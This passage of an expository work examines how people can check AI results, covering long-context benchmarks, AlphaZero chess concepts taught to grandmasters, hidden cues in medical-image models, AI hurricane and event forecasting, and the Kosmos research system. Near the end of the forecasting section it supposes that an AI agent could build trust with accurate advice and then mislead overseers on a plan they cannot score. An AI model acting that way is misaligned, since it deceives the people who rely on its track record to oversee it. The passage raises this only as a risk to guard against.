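Within a given type of task, scores were 2.1 points lower when the amount of evidence was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. The same comparison gave a drop of 1.7 points for length, 1.6 for the number of steps and 1.1 for dispersion. Extra length lowered scores more when the evidence was scattered, by 2.0 points instead of 1.1. Qin and colleagues call these associations strong, but a point or two is small compared with the collapse in the word lists. Natural documents seldom contain eight near-perfect decoys, and none of these texts came close to a million tokens. The true effect of the number of steps may also be larger, because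 the measurement was noisy. The two models that counted the steps agreed on only 66% of the questions.

### Dividing the work

A system can avoid the limits of a single pass by splitting up the input. Sandlund trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to do this with two tools, one that reads a chosen stretch of the document and one that starts a fresh copy of the model with its own task. Each copy had a context window of only 8,000 tokens. To count items, the first copy gives half of the document to each of two others, which keep dividing it in the same way until the pieces are small enough to read. Each copy then returns its subtotal to the copy that started it. To follow a chain, each copy reads a stretch, updates the notes it received and passes them on. Reading a million tokens in 125 pieces of 8,000 takes about 125 times fewer comparisons between tokens than reading them all at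 once, not counting the instructions and notes that the copies exchange.

On OOLONG-synth, this system scored 56% at 80,000 tokens and 47% at 320,000. GPT-5.4, with the entire document in its million-token window, scored 54% and 48%, so both were wrong about half the time. At 160,000 tokens, the small model scored 46% and GPT-5.4 scored 56%, but with 30 questions per length, even a ten-point gap could be chance. On RULER, the system found planted facts every time at every length, but its accuracy at tracking a variable through a chain of changes fell from 100% to 64%, perhaps because one copy's mistake carries over to all the later copies.

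Models do not automatically divide work well. When Sandlund gave the same tools to Opus 4.6 without special training, it started so many copies of itself that a 100-question test cost $300, and it still overcounted. Recursive Language Models, a 2025 method that Sandlund describes, instead relies on models' existing ability to write code. The document stays outside the context window, and the model writes short programs to search or split it, looks at small results and calls further models on the pieces. According to Sandlund, this method beat the underlying models alone at finding and combining information, even on inputs that fit in their context windows.

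Some subtotals cannot be added together. If one agent finds 60 customers who complained in the first half of the year and another finds 60 in the second half, the total is anywhere between 60 and 120, depending on how many complained in both. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention has a related weakness, because its output is a weighted average. An average alone is not enough to calculate the new average when a value is added. For example, a segment with the values 0 and 2 and a segment with the single value 1 both average 1, but adding a 0 to each changes their averages to 2/3 and 1/2.

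Their remedy is a running total kept outside the model as a list of 2,048 small numbers. A fixed rule turns each customer's name into a position in that list and a value, and high values are rare. If the value is higher than the number at that position, the program replaces the number with it, so a repeated name changes nothing. The more different names there are, the higher the numbers tend to be, which lets the program estimate how many different names there are. For a million records, the average error was 1.6%. The program can combine totals from separate segments without adding error by keeping the higher number at each position. Kosmos, a research system covered later, also keeps a shared record outside any one agent's context window.

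Song and colleagues then gave two models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, 174 decisions that depended on such counts, for example whether to act at once because more than 100 users had reported an error. With the full records, Qwen's best score was 31% and Gemma's was 43%. With the running totals instead, they scored 92% and 99%. Part of the gap arose because 80 of the record sets exceeded the 150,000-token limit and were counted as wrong. On the 94 that fitted, Qwen scored 57% and Gemma 80% with the full records, compared with 97% and 100% with the totals. Each decision had only two options, so Qwen's 57% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

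The models could evidently make the decision once they had the number, but they could not reliably get the number from the records. The study is less informative about how well a complete system would work, because the totals came from labels in the dataset. In practice, a model would first have to read each message and decide whether it was a complaint. On a larger set of 1,200 decisions, both models scored 100% when they wrote a program to count exactly, again from labelled records.

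### What a stated window measures

A model's stated context window is a fair guide to how much text it can search for a distinctive fact, but it can be a very poor guide to how much text it can combine facts from. GPT-5.4's score on OOLONG-synth had already fallen to 60% at 40,000 tokens, 4% of its window. Qin and colleagues cite an older finding that the usable length of most models rarely exceeded half the stated length, but no single fraction could fit all of these tasks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than the models in ATLAS, PredicateLongBench and WildTrace and may well score higher, so the differences between tasks are probably more lasting than the scores.

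The testers could mark the models' answers because they had worked out the correct ones beforehand. An overseer who asks how many customers complained in a million tokens of email has no correct answer to compare against, and a confident figure looks the same whether the model used every message or a tenth of them. Most of these questions are out of reach only because answering them by hand would take too much work, so a person can still check part of the work. If the system kept subtotals, someone can recount one month by hand. If it wrote a program, someone can run it on twenty messages and see whether it gets the number right.

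## AlphaZero: chess ideas that people had missed and could learn

Board games are a good place to look for conclusions that people missed, because the rules settle who won and large collections of recorded games show what people had tried. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee was one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. But Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won. Such low odds therefore show that a move is unusual, but a person may still be able to find it.

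### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo began by training on 160,000 games between human experts, while its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

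For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search then tries out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. During training it ran 800 such simulations before each move. The share of simulations that went to each move, *π*, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Once the game ends with a result *z*, the program adjusts the network's internal settings, *θ*, to reduce

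l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the network forecast 0.2 and went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the share of simulations the search spent on each move. If the network gave two moves 30% and 70%, but the search spent 600 simulations on the first and 200 on the second, the term is about 0.99. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network had given them 75% and 25%, the same as their shares of the simulations. The last term keeps the settings from growing too large. An improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to copy.

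AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours and about 20 million games. Decision Science News made a deliberately high estimate that a young grandmaster, a player with the highest title in chess, has played 365,000 games, or 100 a day for ten years. At that pace, 44 million games would take about 1,200 years. The gap in Go was even wider. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), while AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more. More efficient training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network on one machine in two and a half days, and still used 3.25 million games.

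So nobody could repeat AlphaZero's training by hand. Whether people can learn from the result depends on what makes it strong. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Its network must therefore have been much better at judging which positions were worth examining. A person might learn some of that judgement, but no lesson can teach them to calculate as much as AlphaZero does. DeepMind (2018) estimated that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands.

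Much of AlphaZero's judgement was already familiar to human players. During training, it independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games.

### Reading a new idea out of the network

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. They published a revised version in PNAS, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

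Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*, which has 16,384 entries in one of the layers they studied. They represented a concept as a second list of the same length, *v* (not the forecast above), which you can picture as a direction in the space of all possible lists. Multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding the results, as attention does with a query and a key, gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. With only three numbers, a concept (1, 0, −1) would give a position (2, 5, 1) a score of 1. If a few good moves changed the position to (4, 5, 0), the score would rise to 4.

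To find such lists without deciding beforehand what they should mean, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. They took the line of play it preferred and a line it considered worse, and required that at every step *t*

v · zₜ(preferred) ≥ v · zₜ(worse)

They chose the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that met this condition for several worse lines. This leaves most entries at zero and so discards irrelevant detail. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one.

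Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching. Some applied to a single position, and others were well known. The researchers therefore tried teaching each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. On positions showing the concept, this student chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. To keep a concept, they required the student to improve, and they compared its results with those of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

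A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in its activity for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The novelty test is indirect because it compares a concept with the moves people have played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely have the chance to use it.

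### The queen that turns back

For each surviving concept, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves met the same condition, and presented them as puzzles. In one, White's queen and rooks are massed on the right-hand side of the board, facing a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack there by capturing with a rook (Rxh5). According to the 2023 version, the grandmaster who received this puzzle also chose Rxh5. AlphaZero instead moved the queen to White's back row on the left-hand side (Qc1).

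The move looks wrong because it takes pressure off the king, and the plan behind it is slow enough to give Black time to reorganise. AlphaZero's plan was to regroup its pieces on the left, and Schut and colleagues say no other plan kept White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

In another puzzle, which is easier to explain, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves the black pawn on h6, which weakens the black king's shelter. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost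 if the pawn were still on h7. A strong player can follow every step and play out both versions, so people could understand the idea even though they had not discovered it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took the test. They first attempted puzzles without help, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no names or verbal explanations of the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

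| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. The individual gains were 42, 25, 17 and 9 percentage points, although the paper lists 6 for the fourth player, which is what 7 out of 16 would give. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

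On average the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that average, of 0.12, which looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, adding up to 11 extra puzzles, and the usual formula then gives at least 0.32. That puts the average less than three standard errors above zero. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gain, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

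The lack of a control group is a larger problem. No grandmaster took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, and none studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions instead. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have simply learned to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but argue that players this strong look for unobvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

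The players' comments give a little evidence of what they understood, apart from the scores. One called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot", even after seeing the solution. Another explained in detail how a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared an advance elsewhere on the board, so that player had understood at least this plan.

### Learning from a program that has blind spots

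The evidence from Go is on a much larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novelties. The timing fits with people learning from the programs, though some of the improvement could come from memorising the programs' usual openings. The researchers also used a Go program to judge the moves, so "better" partly means closer to what a program would play.

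This matters more because the programs are sometimes wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in the ordinary sense. It steered the game into strange positions where KataGo made serious blunders. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Further training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

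An overseer therefore cannot infer from a program's record against normal opponents that it judges every position soundly, particularly one arranged to mislead it. The same caution applies to the grandmasters' test, which counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. If AlphaZero misjudged a position, a good student would learn the mistake. In chess, people can look for such mistakes by playing the position out against other strong programs.

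### How far "not beyond human grasp" extends

Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp". That is a reasonable conclusion about the ideas in the puzzles, but it is harder to accept for everything the network has learned, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn from examples. The 97.6% of concepts they rejected no doubt include a lot of noise and common knowledge, but the test cannot show whether they also include useful ideas that nobody could be taught. The search also covered only concepts that a single direction can represent. After studying, the best players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles.

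The method also depends on things that chess makes easy. AlphaZero's search supplies a worse plan to compare with each good one, centuries of play give a fair idea of what people know, and a game shows within hours whether a plan works. Schut and colleagues suggest that the framework could apply to other systems, but they did not try it on any. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects their work to AI researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods of this general kind, which need no human labels, should continue to work on superhuman systems. A chess program is a narrow test of that argument because it has no reason to mislead the people who study it.

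The first attempts outside games have been in biology. Brixi and colleagues (2025) found activity inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, that matched known features such as the boundaries of the coding parts of genes. McGrath and colleagues had similarly found that a chess network learned, without being taught, concepts that specialists already knew. In January 2026 the company Goodfire reported something closer to a new idea. It found that a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which Goodfire described as a new class of marker for the disease.

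Anyone with the right equipment can measure those lengths, so doctors could test the marker on new patients without trusting the model. They would have to check that the lengths reflected the disease and not, for example, how each clinic stored its blood samples.

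## Predictions judged by their results: medical images, hurricanes and world events

People can test a prediction without knowing how it was made, by recording it and later comparing it with the result. Such tests are especially useful for AI models that produce only a number or a line on a map. These models are harder to learn from than AlphaZero because they give experts no plan to play through.

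### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 13,025 others. The networks predicted several things that specialists had not thought a retinal photograph contained, or could not measure from one. In the larger of two test groups, their estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average. Guessing the average age for every patient would have given an average error of 7.1 years.

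For sex, the networks had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The training set held about 1.8 million photographs. Someone who spent ten seconds on each could see them all in about two and a half working years, so the quantity alone did not prevent a person from finding the result. Doctors may have missed the difference because they already know a patient's sex and have no reason to look for it. Training, by contrast, corrected the network each time it was wrong.

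To find the cue, Poplin and colleagues trained further networks that also mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction. Eye doctors examined the maps for 100 photographs without knowing what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps show researchers where to look, but not whether the cue is a shape, a colour or something else. They also came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97, and the stronger networks may have used a different cue.

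### Race from X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays, covering 243,637 patients and 823,380 images, to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists cannot do this from an X-ray. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they had not trained on, so a quirk of one hospital's equipment is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers could not find which part of the image the networks relied on.

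The researchers then tested the obvious suspects, either by predicting race from the suspected cue alone or by removing it from the images.

| Information available for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age alone (mammogram patients) | 0.61 |
| X-rays with the detail of dense bone removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
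| X-rays with any one-ninth of the picture blanked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |

None of the suspected cues was enough on its own, and removing bone detail or part of the picture made little difference. When the researchers filtered out the large shapes and left only fine texture, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. The networks may combine many weak signals spread across the picture. Banerjee and colleagues accept this possibility, since their tests mostly ruled out cues one at a time.

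These predictions are therefore out of reach by understanding, though later research may still find an explanation, as Goodfire did for the Alzheimer's model.

### The danger of an unknown cue

One risk is that a network trained for something other than predicting race will use a patient's race without anyone noticing. Banerjee and colleagues froze the settings of a network they had trained to detect disease, then trained only a new final step to predict race from its internal numbers. This step reached an AUC of 0.86, so the disease network had picked up information about race. The test does not show that the network used this information in its diagnoses, but if it did, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell.

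An overall score can hide the harm to a minority. Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease and 1,000 of them belong to a minority. A model that detects 95% of the cases in the majority and 60% in the minority detects 91.5% overall. A hospital that compared only the totals would choose this model over radiologists who detect 90% in both groups.

Scoring each group separately would expose the problem, but only if the hospital has recorded who belongs to which group. Nobody knows which groups to compare if the cue hasn't been identified. The cue may also stop working. For example, a model might learn that X-rays from a portable machine usually show very sick patients, then fail when the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone. Tests at other hospitals reveal some of these failures, and a hospital can find more by continuing to score the model after adopting it.

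### How a model learned to forecast hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Traditional models solve the equations for heat and moving air on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of data about the global atmosphere and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state a short time later, then uses that prediction to make the next one, continuing up to 15 days ahead. Such a forecast takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

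The model can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 200 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast probability is 20%. Forecasters can check such probabilities over many forecasts by seeing whether the winds arrive in about a fifth of the cases where the model gave 20%.

If each number in the training data takes four bytes, 20 terabytes is about five trillion numbers. Someone reading one a second would need more than 150,000 years. But people could already make the same kind of forecast from the equations, so they can measure how much the learned patterns add. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, DeepMind's paper, published in *Nature* in August 2026, found that three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

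The developers cannot fully explain the result. Experts thought that forecasting a storm's strength required very fine detail, because strength depends on processes close to the storm's centre. But the model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres wide, and Google DeepMind calls the model's accuracy at that scale an open research question. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, as saying that not knowing why the model is right "makes us a little uncomfortable".

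### Scores against the National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts too, and its *Forecast Verification* lists individual errors back to 1970. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of a storm's centre.

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compared the forecasts for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track errors up to 6 September were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind still led in forecasting storm tracks in mid-October.

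By then the model had also done well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida. Three days ahead, it forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the closest. The main traditional models put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. A single storm is weak evidence, though, and the official forecasters can also do very well. According to slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa in 2025 were comparable to the official ones or slightly better. Four days before Melissa reached Jamaica, the official track was off by 11 nautical miles.

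The 30% is a comparison between AI and forecasters who had access to it, not unaided people. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended forecasts in 2026. The official forecasters could therefore see the model's output, and they were less accurate when they departed from it.

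Some of that loss was deliberate. The Center accepts slightly larger errors in return for steadier forecasts, because forecasts that swing back and forth every six hours make it hard to decide whether to evacuate. During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track error overall but jumped about at first. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner, an advantage that average error alone doesn't show.

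Forecasters also know some of the models' weaknesses from earlier scores. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested two DeepMind weather models on storms from 2025 and found that both underestimated the winds. The European weather centre's AI model did much worse, according to Local 10, forecasting storm strength less accurately than simple historical averages. The Center's specialists therefore compare and blend several models, and check them against live measurements from aircraft and satellites.

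A reliable score also lets people accept an improvement from an unfamiliar source. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for the European model's estimates of storm strength. Claude Fable 5, a language model, designed and built the entire system in a few hours, with a few instructions from one scientist. The corrected forecasts are competitive with the best in operational use, and meteorologists can establish this from the forecast errors regardless of who or what wrote the code.

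### Forecasting what people will do

Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems put probabilities on future events, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI system had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

Earlier systems did far worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one general language model combined with a news search came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Even those ranks overstate how well the systems did, because many people answer only a few questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions in spring 2026, 33rd place is below the middle. The winners in September may have used better search and better ways of combining forecasts as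 well as newer models.

In a separate comparison in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead is like giving 61% to what actually happened when the other side gave 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

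A tie on so few questions could still hide a real difference. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose that *p* is 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% expects 0.22. The first term, 0.21, comes from chance, and neither forecaster can reduce it. By the standards of the drug example, it would take about 660 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart, but the professionals answered 99 questions in the spring 2026 round.

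### Why more data helps less

Much of the enormous amount of text about politics and business describes the same few events. A million articles about one company's plan to sell shares are still about one decision. DeepMind's records, by contrast, cover 5,000 storms that all followed the same physical laws. Chaos limits hurricane forecasts too, but five-day forecasts evidently still had room for improvement.

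Some of the information also isn't in any text. If a chief executive has not yet made up her mind, no document contains her decision. Unlike hurricanes, people can react to a forecast. If many customers believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money.

Human forecasters have also already used much of the public evidence. In prediction markets, people bet on events, and the price of a bet reflects what they collectively expect. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions that come with a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined its results for 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems. On the market questions, 442 would have done better by copying the price they received. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the lucky results that so many tests produce.

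The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Dominus found that the superforecasters' median forecast and one AI system came closest to beating the market price. Parity on these questions may partly mean that neither could add much to the market price.

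These systems can give reasons for their forecasts, unlike the hurricane model. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning that three AI forecasting companies gave for their probabilities. Readers can spot a wrong date or a missing fact in it. But a language model can write a plausible explanation that differs from how it actually reached its probability, so its forecasting record is still better evidence of how far to trust it.

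### What scoring requires

Results can make up for a lack of understanding only if there are many similar cases, the results arrive in time to act on them, and people can tolerate the errors made along the way. A plan for a dam, for example, meets none of these conditions.

| Prediction | Similar cases | Wait for the result | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from a retinal photograph | 13,025 test patients | None, since the answer is on file | None in a test |
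| Hurricane track | Hundreds of forecasts a season | Up to five days | Possibly lives, but a new forecast follows in six hours |
| World events | 99 questions in one round | Often weeks or months | A lower place in the contest |
| One dam | One | Years | Possibly permanent damage |

Even the hurricane forecasts provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests. The Center issued 347 official Atlantic forecasts in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*), but many were for the same storm a few hours apart and so tended to share their errors. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named Atlantic storms in 2026, one of which became a hurricane. Franklin's comparison is stronger because it also includes the Pacific, which had a record number of hurricanes.

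Ruling out rare disasters takes a much longer record. If an AI system's plans end in disaster one time in ten, the chance that 29 independent plans in a row succeed is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. An overseer therefore needs 29 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out one disaster in a hundred takes 299. A single success is almost no evidence, since a system whose plans fail half the time has an even chance of producing one.

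Researchers can sometimes test a model on old cases instead of new ones. DeepMind could test its hurricane model on storms from earlier years at no risk to anyone. A language model is harder to test on past decisions, because its training text may include what happened next. For an unprecedented plan, there may be no similar past decisions to use.

An overseer can still ask for predictions that can be checked early. The builders of a dam might predict how much silt will collect in the first spring, and stop if they are badly wrong. This test helps only while stopping is still possible, and an accurate prediction about silt is weak evidence about the fishery ten years later. An agent that pursues its own aims could also give accurate advice for years on decisions that people can score, but mislead them about a plan they are unable to score.

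## Kosmos: an AI system that reads 1,500 papers in a run

Some scientific conclusions go unnoticed because the evidence for them is split between fields whose specialists do not read one another's papers. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave a famous example in 1986. One set of papers showed that fish oil makes blood less thick, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to tighten. Another showed that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood, clumping platelets and vessels that tighten too easily. The two sets did not cite each other, but Swanson connected them and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

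His method is to look for a fact that links a treatment in one literature to a disease in another. The link is a hypothesis that still has to be tested in a trial. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, without doctors or patients knowing who got which. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the others.

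Swanson's link was out of reach only because it was hard to discover. Any doctor could follow it once he had pointed it out. Searching for such links by hand is slow because 1,500 papers form about 1.1 million pairs. Someone who compared one pair a minute would need about nine years of full-time work.

### How Kosmos works

Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced the release in *Kosmos*, and Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) wrote the technical paper, also titled *Kosmos*. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to agents that work in parallel. Some agents search for and read papers, while others write and run code to analyse the data.

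Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which the developers call a structured world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. A paper that one agent reads can therefore prompt an analysis by another. The AI groups in the hidden-profile tests mostly failed to exchange information this way. A run takes up to 12 hours and includes, on average, 166 analyses and 36 reading tasks that cover 1,500 papers. Each agent reads only a small part of the material, so a detail that it leaves out of its summary may never reach the others.

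At the end of a run, Kosmos writes up three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. Every claim cites either a paper or a notebook, which is a file that shows the code for an analysis and its output.

### How much human work a run replaces

Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, and works 174 hours a month. An average run then comes to

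1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 375 + 332 = 707 hours, or about 4.1 months

Seven academic groups that had worked with Kosmos gave a higher figure, estimating on average that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.1 months. With only seven answers, which varied widely, the true average could be anywhere from about four to eight months. Allowing only 15 minutes per paper may also explain part of the gap. That is enough time to read about 3,600 words at the 238 words a minute that Brysbaert found. If the average paper has 6,000 words, reading it takes 25 minutes and the total rises to 5.5 months.

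The two estimates also measure different things. The 707 hours include every dead end that Kosmos explored, whereas the groups estimated how long they would need to reach the same findings. A good laboratory might do that without reading most of the 1,500 papers. The groups' estimates roughly doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, so each later cycle added about a third as much as each of the first five. By either measure, people could do most of the work in a run if they had enough time.

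### How many of its statements are right

Edison took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Combining several results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

For data analysis, the scientists tried to reproduce the result with their own code. In one case, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. The scientist who repeated the calculation found only a weak correlation and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

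Statements that combine results matter most for Swanson's kind of discovery, and they were the least reliable. In one example, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane fats in mice whose brains had cooled and 30.0% in mice that had stayed warm. Kosmos took this as a sign that the brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. The evaluator was not convinced, because untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and a change this small might not affect the membranes. According to Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as if they were scientifically important.

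An argument often needs several such statements. If three statements are independent and each has a 57.9% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.579³, or about 19%. For three data-analysis statements, it is about 62%. Because the sample had only 19 combined statements, their true accuracy could be from about 36% to 77%, so the chance that three are all right could be from about 5% to 46%.

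Even the 57.9% figure overstates the accuracy of combined statements, because Edison told their evaluators to assume that the evidence was correct and to judge only whether the conclusion followed from it. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis and one claim from the literature, each of average reliability, the chance that both are right and the conclusion follows is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

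Edison, which sells access to Kosmos, ran this evaluation and chose the three reports. Several of the scientists who assessed Kosmos's output co-authored the paper.

### A finding that Kosmos reproduced

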